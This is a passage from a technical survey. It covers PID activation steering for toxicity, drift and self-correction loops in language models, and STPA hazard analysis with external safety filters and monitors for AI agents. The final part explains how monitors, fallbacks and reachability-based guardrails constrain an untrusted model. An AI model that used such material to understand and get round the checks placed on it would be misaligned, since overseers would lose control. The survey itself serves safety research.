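Proportional steering alone accounts for most of the improvement. On Gemma2-2B, it reduces the number of outputs classified as toxic from about 42 per thousand to 7, and adding the extra terms reduces it to 5. The spreads with and without the extra terms overlap on both toxicity measures in the table. The difference was clearer when a larger model, QVQ-72B, was used as a third judge, with 3.4% toxicity with the extra terms against 3.7% without them for Gemma2-2B, and 4.9% against 5.7% for Llama3-8B.

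PID Steering did better on every toxicity measure for both models, so the advantage is probably real but small. Some of it may come from additional tuning, because PID Steering has three gains to adjust and the proportional method has one. On Gemma2-2B, toxicity fell sharply as the integral gain K_i rose from 0 to 0.05 and then leveled off.

PID Steering also works on image generators. With FLUX, it gave pictures a stronger cyberpunk or steampunk style than Mean-AcT did at medium steering strengths, but the pictures matched the requested content slightly less well.

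### A few dozen layers are not the long run

Steady-state error is the error that remains after arbitrarily many steps, but a language model typically has only a few dozen layers, so the error at the last layer matters more. In the cruise-control example with K_i = 0.01 and no derivative term, the integral term eventually removes the whole error, but after 30 steps the error is still 1.16, compared with 2.00 under proportional control alone. A larger K_i acts sooner, but the last layer may then fall in the middle of an overshoot. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that depth is finite and that nobody knows at which layer the error will settle, and they recommend fast integral action with some derivative damping.

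The comparison to a hill with a constant slope also simplifies the problem. Each layer has its own weights, so A(k) and w(k) change at every step, and the error may not settle at a fixed value. The formula for the steady-state error assumes that A(k) and w(k) converge.

The stability proof also has a gap. Let M be the most that any A(k) can amplify a vector, and q the most that A(k)·(1 − K_p) can. Nguyen and colleagues state that the loop with an integral term is input-to-state stable if q + M·K_i is below 1. Their proof gets a sign wrong in the equation for the eigenvalues of a matrix that bounds the error. With the sign corrected, that matrix has an eigenvalue above 1 for every positive K_i, so the argument no longer proves stability.

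An unstable loop can also meet the condition. Take A = −0.5, K_p = 0 and K_i = 0.1, which gives q + M·K_i = 0.55. The loop has an eigenvalue of about 1.03, so errors eventually grow by about 3% per layer. This happens because a negative A reverses the correction, while the condition, much like the small-gain theorem, depends only on magnitudes. If A is a positive constant, the condition guarantees stability. Nguyen and colleagues cite evidence that the errors at different layers of real models point in broadly the same direction, so the positive case may be the relevant one. Their result for the full PID controller builds on the same condition and has the same flaw.

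The proof also assumes that the disturbance w(k) stays bounded. But w(k) includes the error of approximating a layer by a matrix, which grows with the distance between the steered activations and the target. The controller therefore affects the disturbance, whereas an aircraft's autopilot doesn't affect gusts of wind. The assumption is reasonable for gentle steering but less so for strong steering.

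### Feedback from a dataset, not from the current run

A feedback controller measures the system it is controlling and responds to the measurements. In PID Steering, r(k) is an average over training prompts. The method computes every steering vector in advance and applies the same vectors to every text the model processes, so it does not adjust them in response to the current text.

Suppose the average error at some layer is 2 and the steering vector corrects by exactly that amount. A text with an error of 3 still has an error of 1 after steering, and a text with no error ends up 2 past the target. A controller that worked like a thermostat would have corrected the two texts by different amounts. The integral term doesn't help, because it sums the average errors of the training prompts and contains no information about the text being steered.

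Computing the vectors layer by layer involves some real feedback. The researchers measure the error at each layer after correcting the earlier ones, so a correction that is too weak affects the next measurement. This loop runs on the training prompts and ends before anyone uses the model. When the researchers instead compute all the vectors from unsteered runs, there is no feedback even at this stage.

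Directional Ablation is a partial exception. Its direction is fixed in advance, but it removes more when the current activation has a larger component in that direction. Nguyen and colleagues also describe two methods from 2024 that respond to the current run. Linear Semantic Control moves activations into a permitted region as the model generates each token. RE-Control learns to predict the quality of the final output and adjusts the activations accordingly. Nguyen and colleagues note that Linear Semantic Control relies on a linear approximation, while RE-Control depends on accurate predictions and adds computation.

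A language model generates text through two nested loops. The inner loop runs through the layers to produce a token, and the outer loop adds that token to the input for the next one. Even a controller that measured the current activations at every layer would cover only the inner loop. PID Steering's integral term sums errors only across the layers, so it does not accumulate error and strengthen the correction as a text drifts off its subject over several pages. Correcting that drift requires something that reads the growing text, such as a monitor that adds reminders during a conversation.

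## Language models that reread and revise their own output, 2025 to 2026

Before each reply, a chatbot rereads the conversation so far, including its own replies. An early mistake or a gradual change of tone therefore becomes part of the input for every later reply. In 2025 and 2026, researchers measured whether such deviations fade, persist or grow over many turns, and whether a model that revises its own work removes more errors than it adds.

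### Drift in long conversations

Context drift is the gradual departure of a model's replies from the user's original instructions. A common view is that it grows with the length of the conversation, but Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, argue that it levels off. They compare the tested model with GPT-4.1, which reads the same conversation along with the user's original goal. If q(y) is the probability that the tested model gives to an output y at turn t, and p(y) is GPT-4.1's, the drift is the Kullback–Leibler divergence

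D(t) = Σ q(y)·log(q(y)/p(y)).

It is zero if the two models agree exactly, and large if the tested model favors words that GPT-4.1 considers very unlikely. From one turn to the next, it follows

D(t+1) = D(t) + g(D(t)) + η(t) − δ(t),

where g is the systematic tendency, η is a bounded random disturbance and δ is the effect of a reminder of the goal. If g pushes high values down and low values up, D settles around an equilibrium. For example, D(t+1) = 0.5·D(t) + 5 − δ(t) settles at 10 without reminders, and at 8 if every turn includes a reminder with δ = 1. A single reminder lowers D by 1 at the next turn, by 0.5 at the one after, and so on, so in this model a lasting improvement takes regular reminders.

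In one experiment, models spent eight turns rewriting a passage as three formal bullet points while the user asked for conflicting changes, such as adding a personal anecdote. With reminders at turns 3 and 6, the estimated equilibrium fell from 20.4 to 17.6 for Llama 3.1 8B but rose from 14.8 to 15.7 for the larger Llama 3.1 70B.

In another experiment, the two Llama models and Qwen2 7B played customers of a shop or an airline, with reminders at turns 4 and 7. The average divergence fell by 6% to 12%, and the average score from a judge model rose from about 2.8 to 3.4 out of 5.

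The size of D is hard to interpret because D compares two different models. A model that followed every instruction but preferred different words from GPT-4.1 would have a high D on every turn without drifting.

### A negative slope without a restoring force

Dongre and colleagues estimate the equilibrium by fitting a straight line, a + b·D(t), to the change D(t+1) − D(t) and finding where the line crosses zero, at −a/b. They interpret a negative slope b as a restoring force, but independent noise also produces a negative slope.

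Suppose D at each turn is drawn independently from the same distribution, with variance s². After an unusually high value, the next is probably lower, though nothing pulls it down. The covariance between D(t+1) − D(t) and D(t) is 0 − s², so regressing the change on D(t) gives a slope of −s²/s² = −1. The change has variance 2s², of which the fitted line explains s², so R² is 0.5. The estimated equilibrium is the average of the numbers.

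The table compares this with the published fits. The implied loop gain is 1 + b.

| Model | Reminders | Slope b | R² | Loop gain | Estimated equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | no | −0.96 | 0.49 | 0.04 | 1.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | yes | −1.25 | 0.63 | −0.25 | 0.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | no | −1.05 | 0.49 | −0.05 | 14.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | yes | −1.01 | 0.28 | −0.01 | 15.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | no | −1.43 | 0.72 | −0.43 | 20.4 |
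| Llama 3.1 8B | yes | −2.44 | 0.54 | −1.44 | 17.6 |
| Independent noise | – | −1 | 0.5 | 0 | the average |

Two of the six fits match independent noise almost exactly. All six rank correlations that Dongre and colleagues report are multiples of 1/28, which suggests that each fit used only seven points, the number of changes in an eight-turn conversation. In a series that short, even a random walk, which has no restoring force and spreads without limit, typically gives a clearly negative slope.

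The estimate of 17.6 is also questionable because a loop gain of −1.44 would move the loop away from that value instead of letting it settle there. A deviation of 1 would become −1.44 and then 2.07. An unreliable fit is a likelier explanation than the reminders making the conversation unstable. The customer experiment is better evidence that reminders help, because it compares averages directly, without the regression.

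A stronger test for a restoring force would be to disturb a conversation on purpose and compare it with an undisturbed copy. Researchers have done this for a simpler loop, in which a model repeatedly rewrites or continues its own text.

### Rewriting the same text

In *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models*, Tacheny (2025) gave an 8-billion-parameter model a sentence about music connecting people across cultures, then fed each output back as the next input for 50 steps. Tacheny used two prompts, one to make the wording slightly more natural while keeping the meaning, and the other to summarize the text and then negate its main idea. Tacheny measured how close two sentences were in meaning on a scale where 1 means identical.

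With the paraphrase prompt, similarity between successive sentences was 0.82 to 0.95, and similarity to the original leveled off near 0.75. The text moved moderately away from the original and then stayed in one region. With the negation prompt, similarity between successive sentences ranged mostly from 0.2 to 0.6, similarity to the original stayed mostly below 0.2, and no stable cluster formed.

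The same model can settle or wander depending on the instruction, although this was tested with only one model, one starting sentence and 50 steps. The test for clusters also requires consecutive sentences to be similar, so a loop that alternated forever between two opposite sentences would fail it despite being regular.

*Mutation Without Variation* (Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky, 2026) describes earlier work in which repeated paraphrasing often ended in a two-step cycle. In the paper's own experiments, models changed a small program 300 times in a row, and each valid result became the next input. In 87% of runs, more than 93% of the changes led back to a program structure that had already appeared. Most of the remaining variety came from swapping details, such as "left" for "right", within a few templates. A traditional method that replaces random parts of a program did not converge in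 a comparable way. This narrowing happens while the model's weights stay fixed, unlike collapse through retraining.

### How much inserted text moves a loop

*Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* (Kaplanski, April 2026) reports how much text must be inserted into a recursive loop to move it to another pattern. GPT-4o-mini continued its own text for 30 steps. At a chosen step, Kaplanski inserted 5 to 400 tokens written to look like a natural continuation, then clustered the final texts by meaning.

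Inserting about 40 tokens, roughly two sentences, was enough for half the runs to end in a different cluster from an undisturbed copy. But two undisturbed copies also ended in different clusters 35% of the time, because the model samples its words at random. Inserting 400 tokens, the most in this test, raised the rate about 32 percentage points above that baseline.

Whether the change lasted depended on how much earlier text the loop kept in its input. When it kept only the latest 12,000 characters, the inserted text dropped out after 10 to 15 steps. Even with a 400-token insertion, only about 36% of runs left their original cluster and stayed out until the end, and about 16% ended in the cluster they had entered right after the insertion. When the loop kept the full history, the share of runs that left and stayed out reached 50% at about 400 tokens and leveled off at 75% to 80%. It took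 about 1,500 tokens for half the runs to stay in the new cluster, with a margin of error of about ten percentage points.

A short memory therefore protects a loop from a single misleading insertion, but it also makes a single correction wear off. Reminders also wear off unless the software repeats them or pins them in the context.

Loops that replace the whole text at each step looked far more fragile because the inserted text became the next input. When Kaplanski showed the model the inserted text but used the model's own output as the next input, only 12% to 32% of runs switched.

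Kaplanski calls these patterns "attractor-like" but does not claim that they are attractors in the classical sense. An attractor is a set of states that draws in every nearby starting state. Proving that one exists usually involves calculating how a small change in the state affects the next state, but text cannot change by arbitrarily small amounts, and the visible loop has no equation to differentiate. The loop also includes random sampling and a memory rule that the experimenter chose, so its patterns do not come from the model alone. An algorithm produces the clusters by dividing the texts into a preset number of groups, even if the texts have no natural groups. Finally, 35% of undisturbed pairs ended in different places, so the starting text often does not determine where the loop ends up, as it would inside the region of attraction of a deterministic system.

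### Two rates that decide whether revision helps

For tasks with right and wrong answers, accuracy is a simpler measure than similarity. Suppose each round of revision repairs a share c of the wrong answers and spoils a share e of the right ones. If A(t) is the share of right answers after t rounds, then

A(t+1) = (1 − e)·A(t) + c·(1 − A(t)) = c + (1 − c − e)·A(t).

Setting A(t+1) equal to A(t) gives the equilibrium c/(c + e). The loop gain is 1 − c − e, so accuracy approaches the equilibrium from any starting point unless both rates are 0 or both are 1. The table shows the result for c = 0.2 and e = 0.1, which give an equilibrium of 66.7% and a loop gain of 0.7.

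| Round | Starting at 80% | Starting at 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.0% | 40.0% |
| 1 | 76.0% | 48.0% |
| 2 | 73.2% | 53.6% |
| 3 | 71.2% | 57.5% |
| 5 | 68.9% | 62.2% |
| 10 | 67.0% | 65.9% |

The model is twice as likely to correct a wrong answer as to spoil a right one. Revision still lowers the accuracy of a system that starts at 80%, because that system has four times as many right answers as wrong ones. The revision loop is stable, but it converges to an accuracy below 80%.

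Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) derived this model in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* and tested it on eight language models and eight datasets. They estimated both rates from a single round, and the resulting curves closely matched the measured accuracy over five rounds. When they changed the initial accuracy, the final accuracy stayed the same, as the formula predicts.

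A round of revision improves accuracy A only if c/e, the rate of correcting wrong answers divided by the rate of spoiling right ones, is greater than A/(1 − A), the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. This second ratio is 3 at an accuracy of 75% and 19 at 95%, so revision becomes riskier as models improve. *Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) applies the condition to an earlier experiment in which GPT-4 reviewed its answers to 200 school mathematics problems. The number of right answers fell from 191 to 183. Since nine answers were wrong at first, GPT-4 would have had to correct wrong answers at more than 21 times the rate at which it spoiled right ones to improve its score. In a version that used the true answers to keep GPT-4 from changing any right answer, the score rose to 195.

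In *Self-Correction as Feedback Control*, Liu and Meng found the same problem in newer models. Without outside feedback, self-correction raised the accuracy of o3-mini by 3.4 percentage points and of Claude Opus 4.6 by 0.6, left o4-mini unchanged, and lowered the accuracy of the others, including GPT-5. The three models that did not lose accuracy changed fewer than 0.5% of their right answers to wrong ones. The formula gives a similar limit for a model with 95% accuracy that corrects 10% of its wrong answers, which breaks even if it changes 0.53% of its right answers to wrong ones.

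Liu and Meng also changed the prompt so that GPT-4o-mini had to verify its answer before revising it. The share of correct answers that it changed to wrong ones fell from 2% to 0%, and revision went from losing 6.2 points to gaining 0.2. However, the new prompt did not make the model much better at correcting its mistakes.

### Why the two rates may change

The two-rate model treats c and e as constants, but c tends to fall over successive rounds because the easiest mistakes disappear first. Suppose a language model starts with 100 wrong answers and never spoils a right one. In each round it has a 40% chance of repairing each of 50 wrong answers, and it cannot repair the other 50. On average, it repairs 20 of 100 in the first round, so c is 0.20. In the second it repairs 12 of 80, so c is 0.15, and in the third c is about 0.11. The two-rate model predicts 100% accuracy in the long run, but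 50 answers stay wrong.

The rate at which revision damages right answers can also rise. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) reports that models checking their own work became less and less able to recognize right answers that stayed in the correction loop. This is partly expected, since a right answer stays in the loop only if the model has already rejected it.

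In *Self-Correcting Large Language Models* (2025), accuracy rarely kept improving after the first one or two rounds of revision, and it often fluctuated slightly. If the rates at which revision corrects wrong answers and spoils right ones are constant and add up to less than 1, accuracy moves in only one direction, so these fluctuations must come from changing rates or random variation.

The rates c and e also depend on the information the model receives. When Reitich gave Llama 3.2 Mistral's worked solution to each of 500 arithmetic problems, Llama's accuracy fell from 83.8% to 67.4%. When Mistral received Llama's solutions, its accuracy rose from 34.6% to 85.2%. Reitich therefore treats the rates as measurements of a particular procedure on particular tasks, not as fixed properties of a model.

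### What an outside check adds

A checker can reduce the damage by limiting which answers the model revises. If the model revises only answers rejected by a checker that rejects 90% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones, the earlier rates of c = 0.2 and e = 0.1 become 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 and 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. Equilibrium accuracy rises from 66.7% to 94.7%, although the model is no better at repairing answers.

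This calculation assumes that the checker makes an independent judgment each time. A fixed set of software tests gives the same program the same result every time, so rerunning the tests won't catch a wrong program that has already passed. If the checker is another agent, its corrections may also arrive late and destabilize the loop.

The survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024) found that self-correction works well where reliable outside feedback is available, but found no earlier work showing success on general tasks with feedback from a prompted language model alone. More recent methods for mathematics build the check into the procedure. The table gives the rates reported by *AMTFV* (2026), which verifies answers with tools, and *BiVerify* (2026), which combines forward and backward checks. ProgCo and ProgCo-Py are older methods that check answers with programs.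 The last column is c/(c + e), the starting accuracy above which revision at the same rates would lower accuracy.

| Method | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers spoiled | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProgCo | 9.4% | 3.7% | 72% |
| ProgCo-Py | 12.2% | 4.2% | 74% |
| AMTFV | 18.4% | 2.8% | 87% |
| BiVerify | 40.3% | 4.1% | 91% |

BiVerify corrected 261 wrong answers and made 22 correct answers wrong, which raised accuracy from 46% to 66%. It outperforms ProgCo almost entirely because it corrects more mistakes. The same rates of correcting and introducing mistakes would lower the score of a model that already answers 95% of such problems correctly.

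A check can also miss many errors. In *LLMs as ASP Programmers* (2026), models translated problems into logic programs. Average accuracy was 54.6% without revisions and 78.0% with them. But with DeepSeek V3, more than a third of the outputs that passed the check were wrong.

*Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?* (Wu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) warns that a checker's acceptance rate can rise while the share of right answers falls. This can happen if revision makes wrong answers more convincing. Suppose the checker keeps accepting 90% of right answers, but its acceptance of wrong ones rises from 10% to 40%. If the share of right answers falls from 80% to 70%, the overall acceptance rate still rises from 74% to 75%.

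The method uses repeated checks to estimate the probability that the current answer is right, and stops revising once that probability reaches c/(c + e). On a deliberately difficult school mathematics test, its final accuracy was 60.6 percentage points higher than that of a procedure that always revised five times. It averaged 0.72 revisions, so most of the benefit came from leaving answers alone. Estimating c and e required up to 300 examples with known results, and when the checker can barely distinguish right from wrong answers, errors in these estimates can reverse the decision whether to revise.

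### CyberCorrect

*CyberCorrect* (Wu, Liu and Shu, 2026) uses control theory to design the whole correction procedure. A detector gives each answer an error score from 0 to 1. The score combines disagreement among five sampled solutions, the model's stated confidence in each step, and its judgment of whether each step follows from the one before. A controller then writes a specific instruction, such as to recompute the arithmetic in step 2.

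The procedure stops after three rounds, or sooner if the score changes by less than 0.05. If the score rises by more than 0.1, it restores the previous answer. If the answers alternate, it picks the one with the lowest score.

CyberCorrect raised GPT-4's accuracy on 440 reasoning tasks from 58.4% without correction to 79.8%. The best competing method reached 73.6%, and a simple majority vote among five answers reached 67.5%. Accuracy fell to 72.4% without the error detector and to 77.1% without the option to restore earlier answers, so detecting errors mattered more than undoing bad corrections. The tasks somewhat favor CyberCorrect, because GPT-4 generated them from templates that contain the kinds of error the controller is designed to repair. The gain was smaller on MATH, a public set of math problems, where accuracy rose from 51.8% to 59.6%.

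CyberCorrect corrected 68.7% of initially wrong answers. Together with the overall accuracy, this implies that it also made about 12% of initially right answers wrong. Its reported "overshoot rate" of 8.2% is how often the detector's own score rose by more than 0.1, not how often right answers became wrong. If the detector gives a wrong answer a lower score than the right one it replaced, the change doesn't count as overshoot, and the procedure keeps the wrong answer.

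The stopping rule has a similar weakness. The procedure stops when the score changes by less than 0.05, even if the score is still high. If the score moves from 0.80 to 0.78, for example, the procedure returns an answer that is probably wrong according to its own detector.

### Exact feedback, imperfect revision

A revision can fail because the feedback is poor or because the model doesn't use good feedback properly. *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, September 2026) separated these causes by giving 19 models complete and correct feedback. After each draft, a program listed every remaining violation, for example that the text had 112 words and needed 100. Each model attempted three kinds of task, 480 of each, with up to eight revisions per task. The table shows the share of tasks that ended with every requirement met, for seven of the models.

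| Model | Exact word count | Required words | Sentence rules | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.6% | 99.8% | 100.0% | 99.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.0% | 98.8% | 99.2% | 99.0% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 96.2% | 82.3% | 99.8% | 92.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.4% | 50.8% | 97.3% | 75.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 70.1% | 54.8% | 97.1% | 74.0% |
| Qwen3 32B | 30.0% | 40.2% | 97.9% | 56.0% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 1.5% | 24.2% | 26.5% | 17.4% |

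The strongest models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, almost always succeeded on these simple tasks with exact feedback. The figures include first drafts that needed no revision. The tasks also have requirements that a program can count, which most writing and research do not.

Among the other models, larger ones did not reliably do better. Llama 3.1 8B did much better than Qwen3 32B, which is four times as large. Differences in the first drafts do not explain such gaps. When Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 14B revised the same drafts by Qwen3 14B, Llama reached the exact word count in 84.6% of cases and Qwen in 15.8%.

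The word-count task resembles the undelayed corrector described earlier. If a text is d words too long and the model removes k·d words, the error shrinks only if k is between 0 and 2. Jiang and colleagues measured this response by giving each model the same drafts with different targets. When asked for changes between removing 10 words and adding 20, Qwen3 30B-A3B made a median change of zero words. Qwen3 32B could remove too many words when asked to shorten a text and add too few when asked to lengthen it. These patterns also appeared on new texts but explained only part of the models' behavior over several rounds.

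Depending on the kind of task, 79% to 90% of failed runs repeated an earlier draft exactly, and about half or more ended with three identical drafts in a row. Such a draft behaves like an equilibrium at a wrong answer, at least within the eight revisions, because the model writes the same text again even after receiving an exact description of the error.

Jiang and colleagues tested whether the old drafts were keeping the models stuck by deleting the earlier conversation and keeping only the task, the current draft and its feedback. On selected word-count tasks, this raised the chance of writing something new at the next step by 42 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B and 49 points for GLM-4 9B. The final success rate rose much less, by 10.8 points to 21.7% for Llama and by 5.0 points to 8.3% for GLM. On other tasks, deleting the history sometimes made it harder for a model to stop repeating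 itself.

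## Hazard analysis and safety filters for AI agents, 2025 to 2026

An AI agent often can't reverse a payment, unsend an email or recover a deleted file. Engineers therefore have to decide in advance what the system must never do, and enforce those limits from outside the model, which they do not trust. To set the limits, some have borrowed a hazard analysis method common in aviation. To enforce them, they use safety filters, which replace a proposed action when it would make a later failure unavoidable.

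### Accidents without a broken part

Older methods of safety analysis look for parts that might fail. In the early 2000s, Nancy Leveson of MIT proposed treating accidents as failures of control instead. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes a flight simulator whose brake pedals broke, although the pedals in the real aircraft did not. The nose of a real aircraft dips slightly as it stops, but the simulator's software left out this movement, so pilots pressed the brakes longer and harder than necessary. The best solution was to add the missing feedback.

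Their method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), has four steps:

1. List the losses to prevent and the hazards that could cause them. A loss is any outcome that is unacceptable to somebody with a stake in the system, such as a death or a leaked secret. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss under worst-case conditions.
2. Draw the control structure, which shows who or what controls each process and what feedback each controller receives.
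3. Find the unsafe control actions, which are those that would lead to a hazard in a particular context.
4. Work out why a controller might take an unsafe action, and why a safe action might fail to take effect.

Suppose an agent shops with money from its user's bank account, and a separate program, the spending checker, can block an order or pause all spending. Two possible losses are that the user misses a rent payment or goes without medicine. The corresponding hazards are that the account has too little money for the bills and that a necessary order does not go through in time. In the control structure, the user instructs the agent, the agent sends orders to shops, and the checker reads the bank balance before letting each order through.

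The handbook lists four ways in which a control action can be unsafe. The table applies them to the checker.

| Kind of unsafe action | Example |
|---|---|
| Not taking the action | The checker lets through an order that leaves too little for the rent |
| Taking the action | The checker blocks medicine that the user needs and can afford |
| Acting too early, too late or in the wrong order | The checker blocks an order after the shop has charged the card |
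| Stopping too soon or continuing too long | The checker ends a pause on spending before the rent has left the account |

The last kind applies only to actions that continue over time, such as a pause. A stricter checker is not always safer, as in the example of the blocked medicine.

The fourth step is to look for causes. Suppose the account holds $500, the rent is $400, and the agent sends two $60 orders at almost the same moment. The checker tests each order against the same $500 balance, finds that $440 would remain, and approves both, which leaves $380, less than the rent. Every component worked as designed, so a search for broken parts would find nothing. The remedy is to require the checker to reserve the money as soon as it approves an order.

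### An analysis of a hiking assistant

Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, applied a modified form of STPA to an ordinary product, based on the AllTrails assistant that recommends hiking trails inside ChatGPT. GPT-4o suggested possibilities at each step, and the researchers chose among them. They listed 20 groups with a stake in the product, 145 losses and 1,159 hazards, then merged the hazards into 50. Analyzing all the losses took GPT-4o a few minutes and cost less than $2.

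The researchers say they would not otherwise have anticipated some of the hazards, such as recommending trails in ecologically sensitive areas or in hazardous conditions. The later steps also exposed a weakness in a safeguard they had added, a planned dashboard for monitoring the assistant. Nothing ensured that an operator would look at it regularly or keep responding after many false alarms. The researchers then proposed automatic alerts, a process for eliminating false alarms, and a monthly check-in with the operator.

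It is hard to tell how much of this came from the method, because Hong and colleagues did not compare their results with those of a team that simply brainstormed. They also designed safeguards for only three of the 50 hazards. The handbook advises grouping hazards if there are more than about seven to ten, because gaps are harder to notice in a long list. One of the 50 hazards, the lack of a central dashboard, is a missing safeguard rather than a dangerous state.

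Using a language model for the analysis also creates new hazards. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to such a tool. The hazards included a model call missing from the log and a report emailed while validation errors were unresolved.

### How STPA compares with other methods

*A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* (2016) compared STPA with two older methods, fault tree analysis and Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA). Fault tree analysis works backward from an accident to the combinations of events that could cause it. FMEA lists the ways each part or step could fail and scores how severe, likely and detectable each failure is. The 21 student participants identified software safety requirements more effectively with STPA than with either of the other methods, but STPA took them the longest.

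The difference was smaller for an AI product. *Beyond the ML Model* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2023) applied FMEA and STPA to a text-to-image generator. Each method produced 22 findings about preparing training data. STPA produced 16 findings about integrating the model into a product, and FMEA produced 14. Both methods found that a filter for non-English text might remove new English words, including those used by particular social groups. Only STPA found problems between teams, such as one team sending its filtering requirements to another too late. The same researcher led both analyses, so ideas from one may have influenced the other.

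Counting a method's findings does not show how many hazards it missed. *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2023) suggests comparing an analysis with the hazards people report over the system's lifetime, but notes that researchers often compare methods with each other instead.

Other work examines whether people can apply STPA to AI systems, and how consistently. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, tried it on a warning system for sepsis in premature infants, an automatic insulin doser and image generators for storyboards. The steps carried over but needed adapting because some models are opaque and have complex outputs. Thomas (2025), in *Developing STPA Scenarios*, reports that a more formal version of the fourth step is more repeatable and frequently catches unknown flaws, though it takes longer to teach. Google has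 adopted STPA to improve the reliability of its ordinary software. This shows that a large company finds the method practical, but not how well it works.

### Enforcing the rules outside the model

A hazard analysis produces requirements in ordinary language, which a model might not follow. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) proposes turning these requirements into rules that a separate program checks before each tool call. In the paper's example, a user adds an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease, which clashes with a work meeting. A calendar agent moves the meeting and emails the user's colleagues to tell them why. Nobody attacked the system, and the agent is supposed to be able to read the calendar, change events and send email.

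An STPA-style analysis of this agent leads to two requirements. Emails must not contain private information unless the user authorizes it, and the agent must promptly tell everyone attending an event when the event changes. These requirements are then expressed as checkable rules. An event's details are private from anyone who isn't attending it, anything derived from private information is also private, and the agent must email each attendee after every change.

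The simplest way to prevent the leak is to block all email once the agent has read the calendar, but that would also block the required notifications. Doshi and colleagues suggest less drastic options, such as hiding unrelated events from the model before it writes the email, or asking the user to confirm when the email might include private information.

Doshi and colleagues tested the idea with Alloy, a program that checks every possible sequence of steps up to a fixed length. Alloy quickly found sequences that leaked private data without the rules but found none with them, and the agent could still move a meeting and notify the participants. This result applies to a formal model of the agent and its tools, which assumes that every piece of data is labeled correctly. If a real calendar labeled the appointment as public, the rule would let it through. They had not yet built the program that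 would intercept a running agent's calls.

### Monitor, fallback and rule for intervening

Some actions look harmless but cause a failure later. A safety filter handles these with three parts: a monitor that judges whether a proposed action is safe, a fallback policy that supplies a safe alternative, and a rule for when to use the fallback.

The Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, is an early example of a safety filter. Normally, a complex controller that has not been fully verified runs the machine. A switch hands control to a simpler, verified controller before the machine leaves the region from which that controller can recover. The machine gets the better performance of the complex controller, while its safety depends only on the simple controller and the switch.

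A control barrier function can make a gentler correction. It is a function h of the state that is zero or positive when the state is safe, together with a limit on how fast h may fall. That limit shrinks to zero at the edge of the safe region. The filter chooses the permitted input closest to the proposed one. Du and Chan describe using this method to override commands from language models before they reach a machine. For a robot approaching a wall, h could be the distance in meters and the speed limit 0.5·h meters per second. The filter would leave a proposed speed of 3 meters per second unchanged at 10 meters from the wall, but reduce it to 1 meter per second at 2 meters.

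This requires an equation for how the machine moves, so it suits certified low-level controllers running under a language model. A shopping website has no such equation, and a click on "buy" can't be scaled down.

### The best possible future

Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, define safety in a way that also applies to text and clicks. They begin with a margin ℓ(s), which measures how far the state s is from failure and is negative once failure has occurred. The value of a situation z is the best achievable value of the smallest margin from now on:

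V(z) = max over policies of [ min over t ≥ 0 of ℓ(s(t)) ].

A policy here is a rule for choosing actions. If V is negative, failure is unavoidable whatever the agent does.

Suppose a user has a bank balance of $500, owes $400 in rent on Friday, and will receive no income before then. Let the margin be the balance, so failure means an overdraft. If the agent buys nothing, the balance falls to $100 on Friday, and the value is 100. If it spends $150 today, the balance is $350 today but −$50 on Friday, even if the agent buys nothing else. The value after the purchase is therefore −50, and the purchase is unsafe. A checker that tests only today's balance would approve it. The agent can safely spend at most $100.

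The value also depends on what the agent can do later. If it can return the item for a full refund before Friday, the same purchase is safe, because the best policy returns the item and still pays the rent. But this is true only if the filter's fallback policy would return the item.

Ordinary reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and error, usually adds up rewards over time. A large deposit next week could outweigh an overdraft on Friday. Taking the minimum instead prevents this, because a later deposit cannot raise the lowest balance.

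To judge an action a, the filter uses Q(z, a), the value if the agent takes that action now and follows the best policy afterward. In the example, Q is −50 for buying and 100 for not buying. Q provides both the monitor, which lets the proposed action through if its Q is above zero, and the fallback, which otherwise replaces it with the action that has the highest Q.

### Training on consequences

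Nobody can calculate Q exactly for a web page, so Pandya and colleagues trained a language model to estimate it. They started with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small model with about a billion parameters, and treated the score it gives each possible next token as that token's Q. The model acted in a simulator, which returned the true margin after each action, and training adjusted the scores to match. To keep the text intelligible, they allowed only tokens to which the original model assigned a reasonably high probability. Training took 66 to 150 hours on one graphics processor, depending on the task.

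Repeatedly updating Q from its exact definition need not converge, so the training uses a discounted version:

Q(z, a) = (1 − γ)·ℓ(s′) + γ·min( ℓ(s′), highest Q at the next step ).

Here s′ is the next state and γ is 0.99. The discount ensures convergence but gives extra weight to the near future, which can hide a distant failure. In the rent example, if the rent leaves the account k steps after the purchase, the discounted value of buying is 350 − 400·0.99^k. At 13 steps this is about −1, so the filter blocks the purchase. At 14 steps it is about +2.5, so the filter allows the purchase, even though it is certain to cause an overdraft. A γ closer to 1 would let the filter catch failures further ahead.

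### Results in simulated driving

In the main experiment, the model steered a simulated car past two fixed obstacles. It read a description of the car's position and surroundings, then chose to steer left, right or straight ahead. Hitting an obstacle or leaving the road counted as failure. For this task, Pandya and colleagues also trained the model to try to reach the end of the road. They call the trained guardrail ReGuard.

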